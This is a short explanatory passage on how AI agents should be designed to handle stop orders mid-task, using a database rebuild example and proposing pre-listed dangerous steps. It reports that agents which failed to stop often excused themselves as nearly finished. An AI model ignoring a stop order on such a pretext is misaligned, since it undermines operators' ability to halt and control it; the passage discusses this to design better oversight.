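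Anthropic's hard constraints only forbid acts, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by declining. But stopping partway through a task can do harm. If the database agent has erased the old copy and is still rebuilding the new one, an immediate stop could leave the company without a working database. A designer might let the agent finish any step that would be dangerous to interrupt, but agents that failed to stop also commonly gave the excuse that they were nearly finished, which accounted for 14 per cent of failures on SWE-bench Verified. It would be safer to list the dangerous steps in advance. If the agent was in the middle of a dangerous step that wasn't listed, it would warn its operator, then stop if the operator repeated the order.
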